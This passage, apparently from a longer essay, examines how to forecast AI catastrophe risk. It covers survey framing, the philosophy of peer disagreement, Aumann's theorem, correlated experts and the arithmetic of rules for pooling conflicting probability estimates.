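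One of the report's authors replied that "best matching" covers such cases, because someone who expects less progress than the slow scenario describes can still choose it as the closest of the three. He said that the question was about the middle of the range, not its extremes, that more scenarios would have made a long survey longer, and that some people had even complained that AI had *already* reached the slow scenario. His explanation of "best matching" answers the objection that the options left something out, since the three form a partition if everyone reads the phrase as he intends. It doesn't show that three different scenarios would have produced similar answers. Murphy and colleagues found that disagreement between experts and the uncertainty of individual experts each accounted for about half of the variation in forecasts across the survey, but a shift that affected everyone alike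 would not appear in either half.

The second objection turned out to be decisive. The institute had not asked for the probability of each scenario. It had asked what *percentage of the panel* would choose each scenario in 2030, which is a forecast of a vote. Suppose an expert thinks rapid progress has a 20% chance. She expects 90% of the panel to recognise it if it happens, and 10% to choose "rapid" even if it doesn't. Her average forecast of the vote is

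20% × 90% + 80% × 10% = 26%,

which is not her probability of rapid progress. Another expert who thinks that the panel will choose more or less at random would answer 33% whatever he expects from AI. At least one respondent said that he had misread the question as an ordinary one about probability, so nobody can be sure what the 23% measures.

The institute chose this design because people may still disagree in 2030 about whether progress was rapid, but a vote can be counted, so the institute can score the forecasts and reward accurate ones. Ezra Karger, who co-wrote the report, also argued that it is useful to learn what an expert expects his peers to conclude, particularly if he is too stubborn to change his own mind. Karger pointed out that each of the report's main findings rests on several pieces of evidence. One critic accepted that the flaw in this question did not invalidate the other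 results, but noted that two more questions also asked for percentages of the panel and that he had not checked every question as closely. The institute corrected the report, which now states that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose "rapid".

The institute has said it is including tests of framing in the panel's surveys. An obvious test would be to give half the experts a fourth scenario, in which AI barely improves. But lengthening the list would itself shift the experts' probabilities. With a w of 0.3, each of the four scenarios gets at least 7.5%, even one the expert thinks impossible.

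## When another person's disagreement should change your estimate

Once a forecaster knows what question she is answering, she still has to decide how to respond to other people's answers. Suppose she puts the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10% and then learns that someone whose judgement she respects puts it at 60%. She could keep her estimate, adopt his, or choose a number in between. Philosophers have studied this choice since the early 2000s, mostly with examples much simpler than AI.

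### Equals and a restaurant bill

The debate centres on epistemic peers, people who are equally well informed and equally reliable on a question. Kelly (2006) takes the term from Gary Gutting, who applied it to people equal in intelligence, honesty, thoroughness and similar virtues. Kelly adds that peers must also know the same evidence and arguments. Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, instead says that a person counts a friend as a peer on a question if she thinks that, if they disagreed about it, they would be equally likely to be wrong.

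The two tests can give different results. Two AI researchers may admire each other's intelligence and have read all the same papers, yet each may expect the other to be wrong about extinction. They are peers by Kelly's definition, but neither counts the other as a peer by Elga's.

The standard example comes from *Epistemology of Disagreement* (Christensen 2007). Five friends finish dinner and agree to add a 20% tip and split the bill equally. One works out in her head that each owes $43, and another gets $45. The two have done this many times, and when their answers differed, each was right equally often. Neither has drunk more than the other, and neither feels more or less sure than usual. Christensen thinks it obvious that the first friend should become less confident in $43. He also thinks, a little less firmly, that she should give the two answers roughly equal credence.

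That doesn't mean she should believe the answer in the middle. Neither calculation supports $44, and if either friend is right, $44 is wrong. But when theories give probabilities, as the tool and agent views do, equal credence in one that implies 10% and one that implies 60% does mean a 35% credence in catastrophe.

If you think another person's estimate is as reasonable as your own, that seems to be a reason to move towards it. Christensen gives the example of two doctors who share a patient and all the evidence. One gives 65% to theory A of the illness and 35% to theory B. The other has the figures reversed, because she cares less about a theory's simplicity and more about its fit with the data. The treatment for A is excruciating. If the first doctor grants that the evidence supports his colleague's figures just as well as his own, he seems wrong to order the treatment merely because he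 happens to favour A. He should either conclude that she weighed the evidence badly or move towards her estimate.

### The argument for equal weight

The equal-weight view is that a peer's opinion should count as much as one's own. Suppose Ruth and Sam have examined the same evidence and reached opposite conclusions. The argument that Elga and Christensen give then runs roughly as follows:

1. Before she worked on the question, Ruth thought that she and Sam were equally likely to be right if they disagreed.
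2. Since then she has learned only what each of them concluded and how she reached her own conclusion.
3. She can't use her reasoning on the question to show that Sam is the one who erred, because the dispute is about whether that reasoning is correct.
4. So she should still think that they are equally likely to be right.

Critics attack the third premise most. This premise, independence, requires Ruth to judge Sam's reliability without relying on the reasoning he disputes. She can still discount some opinions. If a friend insists that her son is the best violinist in his school, Ruth can discount this without having an opinion about the boy's playing, because she knows that parents overrate their children.

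Elga defends the premise by imagining that it is false. Two people who think they are equally good at judging horse races watch a long series of races without being told who won. Suppose that whenever they disagree, one of them may reasonably be 70% confident that she is right. After 100 disagreements, she would expect to have been right in about 70 of them, and she could be almost certain that her record was better than his. She would have learned that she was the better judge just by noticing that he kept disagreeing with her, which is absurd. It would be just as absurd if she really were the better judge, because comparing their opinions gives her no evidence of it.

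The full version of Elga's view takes the circumstances of a disagreement into account. If Ruth knows that Sam can't think straight in hot weather, and she would have expected to be right in 80% of their hot-weather disagreements, she should be 80% confident that she is right when one arises. The view also helps with a variant of the restaurant case in which one friend says each share is $43 and the other says $450, more than the whole bill. Nobody thinks the two answers deserve equal credence. Elga's explanation is that, before doing the sum, the first friend would have expected to be right whenever the other's answer struck her as insane. Christensen's explanation is that she has checked her answer against the total, which is far more reliable than mental arithmetic, and has every reason to think her friend hasn't.

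### What happens to the evidence

Steadfast views allow a person to keep her opinion in at least some disagreements with a peer. Kelly, in *Peer Disagreement and Higher Order Evidence*, describes two people with the same evidence about a hypothesis, one 80% confident of it and the other 20%. On the equal-weight view, as he understands it, both should move to 50%. But if the evidence supports 20%, the second person read it correctly and the first badly misread it, and Kelly finds it implausible that they should make equally large changes. The equal-weight calculation uses only the two people's reactions to the evidence and ignores what the evidence supports.

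He adds a case in which peers nearly agree. The evidence supports 30%, but both people misjudge it, one arriving at 70% and the other at 90%. On the equal-weight view, it is reasonable for them to settle on 80%, which would mean that averaging two unjustified opinions produces a justified one.

On Kelly's "total evidence" view, a person should weigh the original evidence together with the evidence that other people's opinions provide. If the original evidence is strong and only one peer disagrees, it may outweigh that peer's opinion. As more peers reach their views independently, their opinions count for more and eventually far outweigh the original evidence. Kelly imagines a mathematician who finds a valid proof of a famous conjecture and shows it to one colleague after another, each of whom independently declares it unsound. Even though the proof is valid, she would be unreasonable to remain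 practically certain of it, because people who make mistakes in proofs often feel just as sure.

This seems right as an account of what makes a belief reasonable, but it is hard to use as advice, because a person who has misread the evidence will also think that the total evidence favours her. Kelly replies that, unlike two thermometers with different readings, peers who have compared their reasons have heard each other's arguments, and each may have seen exactly where the other's fails. This applies to some disputes about AI, such as when someone multiplies probabilities incorrectly, but much less when the two sides weigh a historical analogy differently.

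The dispute matters less for someone who can't assess the evidence. Kelly accepts that an onlooker who knows only that two equally well-informed people say 20% and 80% can reasonably adopt 50%. So both views can support splitting the difference for someone who has only the two estimates, provided she has reason to think the people who gave them are equally reliable.

Lackey (2010), in *A justificationist view of disagreement's epistemic significance*, argues that the right response to disagreement depends on how much justified confidence a person had to begin with. In one of her cases, someone adding up how many members of a department will attend a conference remarks that two and two make four, and a colleague of many years replies that they don't. The speaker knows that she is sober, sincere and paying attention, but can't be nearly as sure that he is. Because she was so well justified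 at the start, this information about herself gives her reason to favour her own answer, and the most likely explanation is that something is wrong with him. In the restaurant case, she is much less justified in her answer, so the same kind of information doesn't help, and she must adjust her answer.

Besong objects in *Disagreeing with Confidence* that Lackey's view permits dogmatism if personal information always breaks the tie when a person has high justified confidence. Even if this objection fails, Lackey's exception offers little support to people who are 99% sure about AI. They may feel as certain as the colleague who can add, but they lack the same justification, because no method for predicting what superhuman AI will do is as reliable as adding two and two.

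### A rule that advises against itself

As Weatherson points out, the equal-weight view is itself a philosophical position, and able philosophers disagree about it. *More hope for conciliationism*, which defends views of this kind, reports that they have received largely negative attention. Someone who holds the equal-weight view and counts its critics as peers should therefore move towards the critics' position, and so stop believing that one should always move towards one's peers.

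Elga presses this objection against his own side in *How to Disagree about How to Disagree* (2010). In his illustration, which Littlejohn repeats, one consumer magazine recommends toaster X and a rival recommends toaster Y. The first magazine also tells readers that it is worthless and that they should trust the rival, so nobody can follow all of its advice. Elga's solution is to give way to peers on every subject except disagreement itself. This exception looks like special pleading, though Elga can say that every basic method for forming opinions needs a similar one, since no method can coherently recommend abandoning itself. Other defenders reply that a person can follow a rule without being confident that it is correct. Dixon (2024) renews the objection in *No hope for conciliationism*.

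Christensen admitted the awkwardness in the interview magazine 3:16am, saying that he is significantly less confident in the view than he would be if all the excellent epistemologists accepted it, but probably still more confident than the view allows.

The objection is serious for the equal-weight view as a theory but less damaging in practice. Suppose the forecaster who says 10% meets a peer who says 60%. If she is certain of the equal-weight view, she might move to 35%. If she splits her credence equally between that view and never moving, one natural compromise is to average 35% and 10% and move to 22.5%, though this uses the same kind of averaging that is in dispute. Her doubt about the rule reduces how far she moves, but she still has a reason to move.

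### Why two people at 90% may both go higher

Giving a peer equal weight doesn't have to mean taking the average. In an example from Christensen, a doctor works out a drug dosage and is 97% confident in it. Her equally qualified colleague works it out separately and is 96% confident in the same dosage. Averaging would lower the first doctor's confidence to 96.5%, but her colleague's result strongly confirms her own, so she should become more confident.

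In *Updating on the Credences of Others* (2016), Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues call this effect synergy. They argue that giving two opinions equal weight only requires a rule that ignores who holds which, and in the simplest case their rule multiplies the two people's odds. The doctors' odds are 97 to 3 and 96 to 4, which combine to a credence of about 99.9%. Under this rule, two spectators who are each 80% sure that the same horse won a race should rise to about 94%, and two people at 90% should rise to about 99%.

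This works only if the second opinion adds something. The doctors in the medical case may have looked at the same chart, but they did the arithmetic separately and are unlikely to have made the same mistake. *Updating on the evidence of others* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2024) describes a related result by Franz Dietrich, which shows that multiplying opinions about objective chances in effect adds the other person's evidence to one's own. If both people had the same evidence and reasoned about it in the same way, multiplying would count it twice.

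The combined figure also depends on where each person started and whether they have the same evidence. Suppose two people each put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 10%. If both began at 1%, each has found evidence that multiplies the odds by 11. If their evidence is separate, combining it means multiplying the starting odds of 1 to 99 by 11 twice, which gives 121 to 99, or 55%. If both began at 50%, each has found evidence against catastrophe, and combining separate evidence gives about 1.2%. If they read the same report, the figure stays at 10% in either case.

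### Aumann's theorem

In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that two people must have equal credences if they have the same prior, both update on their information without error, and their credences are common knowledge. Common knowledge means that each knows the other's credence, knows that the other knows hers, and so on without end. The result holds even if they have different information and never reveal it.

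A card game shows how people can get there by exchanging only numbers. Someone draws one of nine cards, numbered 1 to 9. Alice learns whether it is in the range 1 to 3, 4 to 6 or 7 to 9. Bob learns whether it is 1 to 4, 5 to 8, or 9. Each knows the other's possible ranges, but not which one the other was told. They each estimate the probability that the card is either a 3 or a 4. The card is actually a 1.

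1. Alice knows that the card is 1, 2 or 3, so she says 1/3. Bob knows that it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he says 1/2.
2. Bob's answer tells Alice that the card is no higher than 4, because with any other clue he would have said zero. She knew that already, so she says 1/3 again.
3. Her second answer tells Bob something new. If the card were a 4, Alice's clue would have been 4 to 6, and after hearing him she would have been certain of a 4. Bob rules out the 4 and moves to 1/3.

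They now agree, but on Alice's original figure rather than the midpoint of 42%. The theorem implies that ideal reasoners will end up with the same number, but it doesn't support averaging as a way to find it.

People who argue about AI don't meet the conditions. Their priors differ, sometimes by a factor of a hundred, and two people with different priors can update perfectly and still disagree. They also make mistakes, and each suspects the other of making more. They may not even know each other's estimates. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the Turing Award for work on neural networks, said in a 2024 video that Yudkowsky was 99.999% confident of disaster. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a page on the website for Yudkowsky and Soares's book, corrects him and calls that an insane degree of confidence.

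So it isn't surprising that participants in a forecasting tournament on such risks failed to converge even after long discussion. Aumann's theorem implies that when people know each other's views and still disagree, at least one of its conditions has failed, but it doesn't show which one or who is at fault.

### Who is a peer on AI catastrophe?

To use the equal-weight view, a person must be able to judge how reliable her opponent is without relying on the disputed reasoning. This is easy with a restaurant bill, because past bills provide a record, but Elga argues that it is often impossible in politics. In his example, Ann and Beth disagree about abortion, and also about whether people have souls, whether doctors may withhold treatment from some very ill infants, and how much rights matter in ethics. Ann thinks Beth is wrong about most of these related questions, so even before considering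 abortion she expects Beth to be wrong about that too. She therefore doesn't count Beth as a peer, so the equal-weight view doesn't require her to move halfway toward Beth's position.

Elga argues that Ann cannot rate Beth by treating the whole cluster of questions as the matter in dispute. If Ann sets aside her views on all of them, she has too little left to form any opinion of Beth's reliability in ethics. She may know that Beth is good at mathematics and a fine judge of films, but whether such talents help with moral questions is part of what they disagree about. The equal-weight view therefore doesn't determine how much weight Ann should give Beth's opinion.

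The dispute about AI has much the same form. Someone who thinks of AI as a tool and someone who thinks of it as an agent will usually also disagree about how training shapes a system's goals, how much intelligence can achieve without experiments, how quickly companies and governments react to accidents, and whether philosophical arguments are any guide to new technology. Each can point to several linked questions on which the other seems wrong. They don't even agree on which credentials matter, since one side values experience building AI systems and the other values years spent thinking about how such systems could fail.

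If Elga is right, two such people can't justify splitting the difference by saying that they are peers. But his answer should also make them uneasy, because once Ann has set aside the whole cluster, she has no neutral reason to think Beth unreliable or herself reliable. The philosopher Machuca argues that in real disputes people have limited or inaccurate information about their own standing as well as their opponents', so they can rarely settle the dispute by trusting themselves. He favours suspending judgement.

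Some parts of the dispute are less fundamental. Thorstad's and Kokotajlo's estimates were millions of times closer on Carlsmith's first premise than on his conclusion, so the two could probably treat each other as peers about when powerful AI will arrive. Elga's view applies to each question separately, and on the narrower questions it often requires people to change their estimates much more than they usually do.

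Expertise is divided in the same way. Suppose catastrophe requires both that AI is hard to control and that institutions fail to contain it. A machine learning researcher puts the chances of these at 60% and 50%, or 30% overall. A political scientist puts them at 20% and 10%, or 2% overall. Averaging the totals gives 16%. But if each knows far more about one step than the other does, it makes more sense to combine the researcher's 60% with the political scientist's 10%, which gives 6%. The average is higher because it relies heavily on the researcher's 50% for institutional failure, a step the political scientist knows better and puts at 10%.

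As with the violinist's mother, a commercial interest gives listeners a reason to discount an opinion that doesn't depend on their own view of AI. An executive whose company sells AI has a motive to call it safe, and perhaps also a motive to call it powerful enough to be dangerous. If he would have said the same thing had the truth been different, his statement is no evidence either way, though his arguments may still be good.

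### When ten experts count as fewer than ten

Elga accepts that enough disagreeing peers can outweigh a person's own judgement. If 99 arithmetical peers independently get a different answer to a sum, she should become extremely confident that they are right. That conclusion depends on the peers having worked independently.

Kelly illustrates this with an observation by the philosopher G. A. Cohen. Nearly all philosophers of Cohen's generation who trained at Oxford accepted the distinction between analytic and synthetic truths. Most of those who trained at Harvard, where the leading thinker rejected the distinction, rejected it too. Counting the philosophers on each side would therefore mostly have measured how many students each department had admitted. Students who follow a good teacher may be more reliable than students who think for themselves, but their agreement adds no evidence beyond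 the teacher's opinion. Even if two experts have never had any contact, their opinions count as one for a listener who knows that they will always react to evidence in the same way.

A standard formula makes this more precise. If *n* experts are equally accurate, and the errors of any two have a correlation of *r*, then their average is as accurate as that of

n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent experts. With a correlation of 0.3, ten experts are worth 2.7 independent ones, and a thousand are worth only 3.3. Nobody has measured the correlation for forecasts of AI catastrophe, and nobody can until the outcomes are known. But many of the people who worry most have read the same few books and talk to one another, and many who worry least have spent their careers in the same companies and university departments.

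People also choose their fields partly by what they already believe. Suppose 1,000 students hear the case for AI catastrophe and it convinces 50 of them. If 40 of those 50 go on to work on AI safety, along with 10 of the unconvinced, a survey of the field will show that 80% of its members accept the argument, although it convinced only 5% of those who heard it. The 5% isn't the right measure of the argument's strength either, because the 50 may have understood it best. Selection can also work in the other direction, since people who think AI will kill everyone may refuse to build it, which leaves the laboratories with less worried staff.

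The page of quotations from If Anyone Builds It is also selective. Everyone it quotes on the danger signed the 2023 statement that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, so it is no surprise that they agree the risk is serious. One of them, the safety researcher Jan Leike, endorsed a range of 10% to 90% only after his interviewer had proposed it, so his answer, though reasonable, hardly counts as an independent estimate.

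### Hinton's two numbers

In March 2023 an interviewer asked Hinton for the chance of AI wiping out humanity. According to *Geoffrey Hinton—Full "not inconceivable" quote* (2023), he laughed, put it somewhere between 0% and 100%, and added only that it was "not inconceivable". In 2024 he said that he actually thought the risk was above 50%, but that he didn't say so because others thought it was lower. Taking into account the opinions of everybody he knew, he put it at 10% to 20%.

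Suppose his own estimate was 55% and the other people he had in mind averaged 5%. To get 15% by averaging, he must have given his own estimate a weight of one fifth, as though he were one of five equals. The equal-weight view could justify this if he had reason to think the others were as reliable as he was, and if they had formed their opinions independently. It would also require him to give proper weight to people more worried than he was, and to ask whether the people he knows are a representative sample.

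If he met those conditions, though, he should have come to believe 15%. His remark that he "actually" thought the risk was higher suggests that he hadn't. In that case, 10% to 20% was a figure he considered suitable for public use, much like the compromise in a jointly signed report. Another reading is that "above 50%" was his estimate before he considered anyone else's view, and that he did believe the lower range. The difference matters to anyone deciding how much to spend on preventing a catastrophe, who should use the number he believes.

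On either reading, listeners lose information when someone reports an adjusted estimate in place of their own. If Hinton's four colleagues each reported 5% and he reported the adjusted 15% instead of his own 55%, an outsider who didn't know about the adjustment would average the five reports and get 7%, whereas the average of the five unadjusted views is 15%. She would have counted the colleagues' opinions twice, once in their own reports and once in his, and given his own judgement a weight of one twenty-fifth instead of one fifth.

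If all five people adjust the same way, each reports 15%. The average is now correct, but the outsider sees that five experts agree exactly and never learns that one of them thinks catastrophe is more likely than not. She may well take their agreement as strong confirmation of the 15% estimate.

Hinton has kept to the lower range in public. In December 2024 he told BBC radio that the chance of AI wiping out humanity within 30 years was 10% to 20%. In a podcast interview in June 2025 he called the same range a gut feeling, and tied it to the hope that people, who still build these systems, are ingenious enough to make them safe. He didn't explain it that time as an allowance for other people's views. If Anyone Builds It's *But experts don't all agree about the risks!* cites only the figure above 50%, as his "independent personal assessment". That figure is better for combining Hinton's view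 with others', since it is adjusted less for other people's views, but neither figure is enough to establish his considered opinion.

### Judging the arguments or the experts

In his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*, the physician and biosecurity researcher Gregory Lewis argues for thorough deference. He thinks that on most questions a person should give hardly any weight to the view she finds most persuasive, and should adopt something like an idealised consensus of experts. One reason he gives is that the experts have already considered the arguments, so someone who starts with their consensus and then adjusts it because an argument impresses her is counting that argument twice. Lewis also distinguishes how likely a claim seems on a person's own assessment of the arguments from how likely she thinks it is after taking other people's views into account. If Hinton had always given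 both numbers and labelled them, readers would not have had to guess which one he meant.

Yudkowsky criticised modesty of this kind in *Inadequate Equilibria*, published the same year. He argues that institutions often reward their members for something other than being right, and that outsiders can sometimes tell where this happens. His main example is the Bank of Japan, whose monetary policy he had thought far too tight. He had sided with economists who criticised the bank, and he believes that its later change of course proved them right. To take that side, he had judged which experts had better arguments and which had reasons to ignore those arguments, without working out a new theory of money himself.

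The example is a fair warning against treating official opinion as expert consensus, but one success is weak evidence of how often such judgements succeed, because people who overrule the experts and turn out to be wrong rarely write about it. Lewis's advice is hard to apply to AI for a different reason, which is that there is no consensus to adopt. Machine learning researchers, safety researchers, economists and superforecasters could each claim to be the relevant experts, so a person who wants to be modest must first decide which group to defer to.

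Yudkowsky and Soares now give readers of their book similar advice about AI. They recommend examining the arguments on each side and treating any explanation of why experts disagree as an afterthought. Their own explanation is that the field is immature. Nearly every scientist on the Manhattan Project, they write, would have agreed that global thermonuclear war posed a substantial risk of catastrophe. The three Turing Award winners who launched modern AI, by contrast, are split two to one on the danger from AI. Yudkowsky and Soares compare AI companies to physicists who grow larger and larger bombs without knowing how they work, and conclude that disagreement in such a field should worry us.

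A lack of consensus is not evidence of safety. But if the field resembles alchemy, that is also a reason to doubt confident predictions of disaster, including Yudkowsky's. He can answer that people don't need to understand a machine to expect trouble from building it blindly. He may be right, but LeCun and others have heard that argument and rejected it, and on Kelly's view their rejection is some evidence against it even if they are mistaken.

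Judging the arguments directly is also much easier for some readers than for others. A reader who can't tell whether training will give an AI system dangerous goals may still be able to check whether an author's earlier predictions came true and whether critics have answered his actual argument.

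## Ways of combining conflicting estimates

Readers who cannot judge the arguments or the people making them may still need a single number. A pooling rule is a formula that combines several people's probabilities into one. When the estimates are far apart, the choice of rule can matter as much as the choice of experts. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 0.1% and a worried expert puts it at 25%, figures from two groups in a Forecasting Research Institute study. Common pooling rules give combined estimates ranging from 0.03% to 12.6%.

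### One pair of estimates under each rule

Averaging the two percentages, which statisticians call linear pooling, gives

(0.1% + 25%) ÷ 2 = 12.55%, or about 12.6%.

The sceptic's exact figure hardly affects this. If she lowered her estimate a hundredfold, to 0.001%, the average would still be 12.5%.

The geometric mean of odds multiplies the experts' odds and takes the square root. The odds are 1 to 999 for the sceptic and 1 to 3 for the worried expert, so the pooled odds are

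√(1/999 × 1/3) ≈ 0.0183,

or about 1 to 55, which is a probability of 1.8%. Here the sceptic's exact figure matters a great deal, since lowering it to 0.001% would bring the result down to 0.18%. Someone who says 0%, as Andreessen does, brings it down to zero however many others disagree. Dietrich and List therefore define the rule only for people who give every possibility some chance.

Multiplicative pooling is the rule that took two people from 90% to about 99%. It treats the two estimates as reports of separate evidence. If both experts started from the same prior, it gives

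pooled odds = sceptic's odds × worried expert's odds ÷ prior odds.

With a shared prior of 50%, the prior odds are 1, and the combined odds are 1/999 × 1/3 = 1/2,997, a probability of about 0.03%. With a shared prior of 1%, the prior odds are 1/99, and the combined odds are 99/2,997, a probability of about 3.2%.

The two answers differ almost a hundredfold because the worried expert's 25% reflects evidence against catastrophe if he began at 50%, and evidence for it if he began at 1%. If both experts began at 0.1%, the sceptic has learned nothing that bears on the question, so the pooled estimate is the worried expert's 25%.

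People often multiply odds without mentioning a prior, not noticing that this assumes a prior of 50% and so applies the principle of indifference. Dietrich and List make the assumption explicit. They think a uniform prior is plausible when group members share no background information, which is hardly true of AI experts. The result also depends on how the possible outcomes are divided. If the uniform prior covers extinction, disempowerment and neither, and both experts divide catastrophe evenly between the first two, the pooled estimate falls by half, to 0.017%.

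*Jeffrey Pooling* (Pettigrew and Weisberg, 2025) defends multiplying odds on the grounds that the order in which people hear opinions shouldn't affect their conclusions. Suppose a voter is 40% confident that X will win one seat and 50% confident that Y will win another, and thinks the two results tend to go together. One columnist gives X 80%, and another gives Y 60%. After reading each column, the voter combines the columnist's figure with her own and adjusts her opinion about the other seat to match. If she splits the difference each time, she ends up 59% confident in Y if she reads about X first, and 63% if she reads about Y first. If she multiplies odds, she ends up at 72% in either order.

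Pettigrew and Weisberg prove that, among rules meeting four conditions, only multiplication guarantees that the order never matters. One condition is that two people at 50% should pool to 50%, because, they explain, two people who know nothing are no better informed than one. But someone with a lot of evidence can also be at 50%. If two people began at 1% on AI catastrophe and separate evidence moved each to 50%, their combined evidence supports 99%.

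### What each rule keeps

The arithmetic mean gives the same answer whether one merges cases before or after averaging. Suppose the sceptic's 0.1% consists of 0.09% for extinction and 0.01% for disempowerment, while the worried expert's 25% consists of 5% and 20%. Averaging each case and adding the results still gives 12.55%. The geometric rule can give a different answer. It takes the geometric mean of the two experts' probabilities for each of extinction, disempowerment and neither, then rescales the three results to add up to 100%. This puts catastrophe at 1.3%, compared with 1.8% when extinction and disempowerment are merged first, because the experts disagree about which kind of catastrophe to expect.

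The same feature can change an estimate that everyone agrees on. In an example from *Opinion Pooling*, two people agree there is a 50% chance of no rain, but one expects any rain to be heavy and the other expects it to be light. Geometric pooling over heavy rain, light rain and no rain raises that estimate to about 51%.

According to a theorem from around 1980, a pooling rule must be a weighted arithmetic average if there are at least three cases, the pooled probability of each event depends only on people's probabilities for that event, and the rule preserves unanimous opinions. Dietrich and List add that such averaging has a practical advantage, because nobody can change the group's estimate of one event by adding other events to the agenda or removing them.

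The arithmetic mean fails a different test, because its result depends on whether the experts average before or after they update on new evidence. Suppose both experts learn of a finding that is ten times as likely if the world is headed for catastrophe as if it isn't. The sceptic moves to about 1% and the worried expert to 77%, and their new average is 39%. If they had averaged first and then updated their joint 12.55%, they would have reached 59%. The geometric rule gives 15.4% in either order. Statisticians call this consistency external Bayesianity. Without it, someone who controls when the group learns of the finding can influence its conclusion.

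The geometric rule gives too little weight to evidence that only one expert has. If only the worried expert learns of the finding, the rule multiplies the pooled odds by the square root of ten, or about three, although the group has evidence worth a factor of ten. Multiplicative pooling applies the full factor of ten. But if both experts learn of the finding before pooling, it counts the finding twice and multiplies the odds by 100.

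| Rule | Result for 0.1% and 25% | Unaffected by merging cases first | Unaffected by when both learn shared evidence | Unaffected by when one learns private evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 12.6% | Yes | No | No |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.8% | No | Yes | No |
| Multiplication | 0.03% or 3.2%, depending on the prior | No | No | Yes |

No rule for combining estimates has every desirable property. A rule that preserves unanimity and handles each event separately must be a weighted arithmetic average, and such an average is guaranteed to be externally Bayesian only if one person gets all the weight.

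All three rules can also fail to preserve agreement about how events are related. The machine learning researcher, for example, gave 60% to AI being hard to control and 50% to institutions failing to contain it, while the political scientist gave 20% and 10%. Both treated the two steps as independent, so their totals are 30% and 2%. Averaging those totals gives 16%, but averaging each step and then multiplying gives 40% × 30% = 12%. Someone pooling a chain of premises like Carlsmith's therefore has to decide whether to average the premises or the conclusions.

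*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2021) links each pooling rule to a method of scoring forecasts. Under the Brier score, the arithmetic mean of 0.1% and 25% scores 0.031 better than the two experts do on average, whether or not the catastrophe happens. The geometric mean of odds has a similar guarantee under a score based on the logarithm of the probability a forecaster gave to what happened. Each rule does well under its own score, so choosing between them on this basis requires a reason to prefer one score over the other.

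### If exactly one expert is right

The arithmetic mean follows from the laws of probability if exactly one of the experts has the right chance and nobody knows which. An outsider is then like someone who can't tell whether a bag holds 10% or 50% red balls, and she should average the two chances. If she trusts one expert more, she gives that expert more weight. Romeijn (2020) shows in *An Interpretation of Weights in Linear Opinion Pooling* that, under certain modelling assumptions, the weights can be read as measures of how well people's judgements lead to the truth.

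This reading also explains why the average gave 39% in one order and 59% in the other. Suppose the finding had a 90% chance of appearing if the world was headed for catastrophe and a 9% chance otherwise. Beforehand, the worried expert would have given the finding a 29% chance and the sceptic 9%. The worried expert predicted it better, so his weight should rise from 50% to 76%. The reweighted average of their new estimates is then 59%, the same as in the other order. The mistake was to keep the weights equal after the evidence had favoured one expert. *Opinion Pooling* makes this point with an example of two people at a racecourse, and concludes that linear pooling's lack of external Bayesianity may not be a serious defect.

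But assuming that one of the experts is exactly right is a strong assumption, since both may be misreading the same evidence. Suppose the evidence supports 1%, and one expert overstates the odds tenfold while the other understates them tenfold. Their estimates are then 9.2% and 0.1%. The arithmetic mean of these estimates is 4.6%, whereas the geometric mean of their odds gives 1%. Or each expert may be right about the evidence they have seen. The full evidence can then support a figure outside the range of their estimates, as it did for the two doctors who agreed on a dosage.

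Dawid, DeGroot and Mortera find a deeper problem with averaging. Suppose you would adopt either expert's probability if you heard only that one, which is roughly what they mean by an expert, and would average the two if you heard both. If the first expert says 10%, you adopt 10%, so you must expect the final average to be 10% too. You must therefore expect the second expert's figure to be 10% on average. The same reasoning applies if you hear the second expert first. Both expectations can be correct in general only if the experts never disagree. So anyone who averages two experts who do disagree must think that at least one of their figures needs correcting even when heard alone.

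A single average can also mislead when the decision depends on more than one period. Suppose one engineer puts the chance of a dam failing at 10% a year and another at 0.1%. If one of them is right, and each is equally likely to be, the chance of failure next year is 5.05%. The dam's expected life is 505 years, the average of 10 and 1,000, whereas a constant risk of 5.05% a year would imply about 20. Anyone who converts a pooled P(doom) into a constant yearly risk faces the same problem.

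The arithmetic mean is the natural way to combine estimates from mutually exclusive positions, such as the tool view and the agent view of AI, because it is fairly reasonable to assume that exactly one of them is right. That assumption is less reasonable for ten people who broadly share a picture of the world but weigh the evidence differently.

### Counting heads and counting camps

Suppose nine experts estimate a 1% chance of catastrophe and one estimates 90%. An outsider can give equal weight to the ten people or to the two positions, but either way she still has to choose a rule for combining the weighted estimates.

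| Rule | Ten people | Two positions |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean | 9.9% | 45.5% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 2.0% | 23% |
| Median | 1% | 45.5% |

The median of the ten people's estimates would stay at 1% whether the dissenter gave 2% or 99.99%. That protects it against a careless or attention-seeking answer, but it also means that the dissenter's reasons can't affect the result until several colleagues accept them. If four of the nine changed their estimates to 90%, the group would be evenly split and the median would jump to 45.5%, and if a fifth did the same, it would rise to 90%.

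The average over positions depends on how opinions are grouped, which is a form of partition dependence. If five of the nine expect AI to stay controllable and four expect it to stay weak, there are arguably three positions, and the average falls from 45.5% to 30.7%.

Counting heads and counting camps are the two ends of a scale, and the correlation between the errors of people in the same camp determines where on it one should be. By the formula for correlated experts, nine people whose errors have a correlation of *r* are worth 9 ÷ (1 + 8*r*) independent ones. If *r* is 0, they count as nine, and the weighted average is 9.9%. If *r* is 1, they count as one, and it is 45.5%. With a correlation of 0.5, they count as 1.8, which gives

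(1.8 × 1% + 90%) ÷ 2.8 ≈ 33%.

This calculation assumes that all ten are equally reliable as individuals and that the camps' errors are unrelated to each other. Even so, it turns a dispute about fairness into a question of how independently the nine reached their views.

### Experts who divide the future differently

The rules so far assume that everyone has answered the same question about the same list of cases. In 2009 the decision analyst Robert Bordley studied how to combine estimates from experts who divide the possibilities into different cases, as experts from different fields often do.

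Suppose a biologist thinks there is a 5% chance that AI will cause human extinction, and has no view on milder outcomes. A political scientist thinks there is a 10% chance that people will lose control of AI, and has never considered what would happen next. Assume that AI can cause extinction only if people lose control of it. The political scientist's probability of extinction must then lie between 0% and 10%, so the average of the two experts' probabilities lies between 2.5% and 7.5%. The biologist's probability of loss of control must lie between 5% and 100%, so the average for that outcome lies between 7.5% and 55%.

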